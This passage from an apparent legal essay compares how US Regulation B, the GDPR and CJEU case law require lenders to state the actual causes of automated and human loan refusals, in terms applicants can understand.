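The American notice is the least detailed, but it could still reveal a clerical error, because an applicant who has never missed a payment would know at once that something was wrong. The GDPR explanation is the most useful for a new application. Only Article 86 expressly requires the bank to explain what the program contributed and what the loan officer did. The applicant needs to know this to argue that nobody really reviewed her case.

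If the program instead checked income first and stopped there, it would never have read her payment record. An American lender would then have to leave the arrears out of its notice, because it did not consider them. Under the GDPR, the counterfactual in the table would still be true, but the first sentence would be false. The bank would have to tell her that it had used only her income, and add that her arrears would also have led to a refusal. Both laws can therefore require a bank to know something about its program that it can't find out by testing inputs and outputs.

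### Causes under the name of reasons

For automated decisions, Regulation B and the CJEU mainly require causes, although both use the word "reasons". Under Regulation B, the lender must give factors it "actually considered or scored", and under the CJEU's ruling, the procedure described must be the one "actually applied". A justification that played no part in the decision is therefore not enough, even if it is sound. The bank that refused a man because of a mistyped postcode may not tell him that his debts were the reason. For the same reason, a bank would take a risk if it asked a language model to explain a refusal and copied the answer into a letter.

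Accuracy isn't enough either. If a bank refused someone a loan and sent her a list of node numbers like the one the rejected job applicant received, the list would fail the CJEU's test because she couldn't understand it. An American lender would break the rule by telling an applicant only that it had used her credit report. In the commentary's example, the applicant's report contains unpaid debts, and the lender has to name them if they led to the refusal.

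The American requirement is weaker when a person makes the decision. The stated reasons must relate to the factors in the applicant's record that this person "actually reviewed". A loan officer with an unconscious bias against foreign-sounding names could honestly list the income and payment record she reviewed, and neither she nor the applicant would learn that the name had made the difference.
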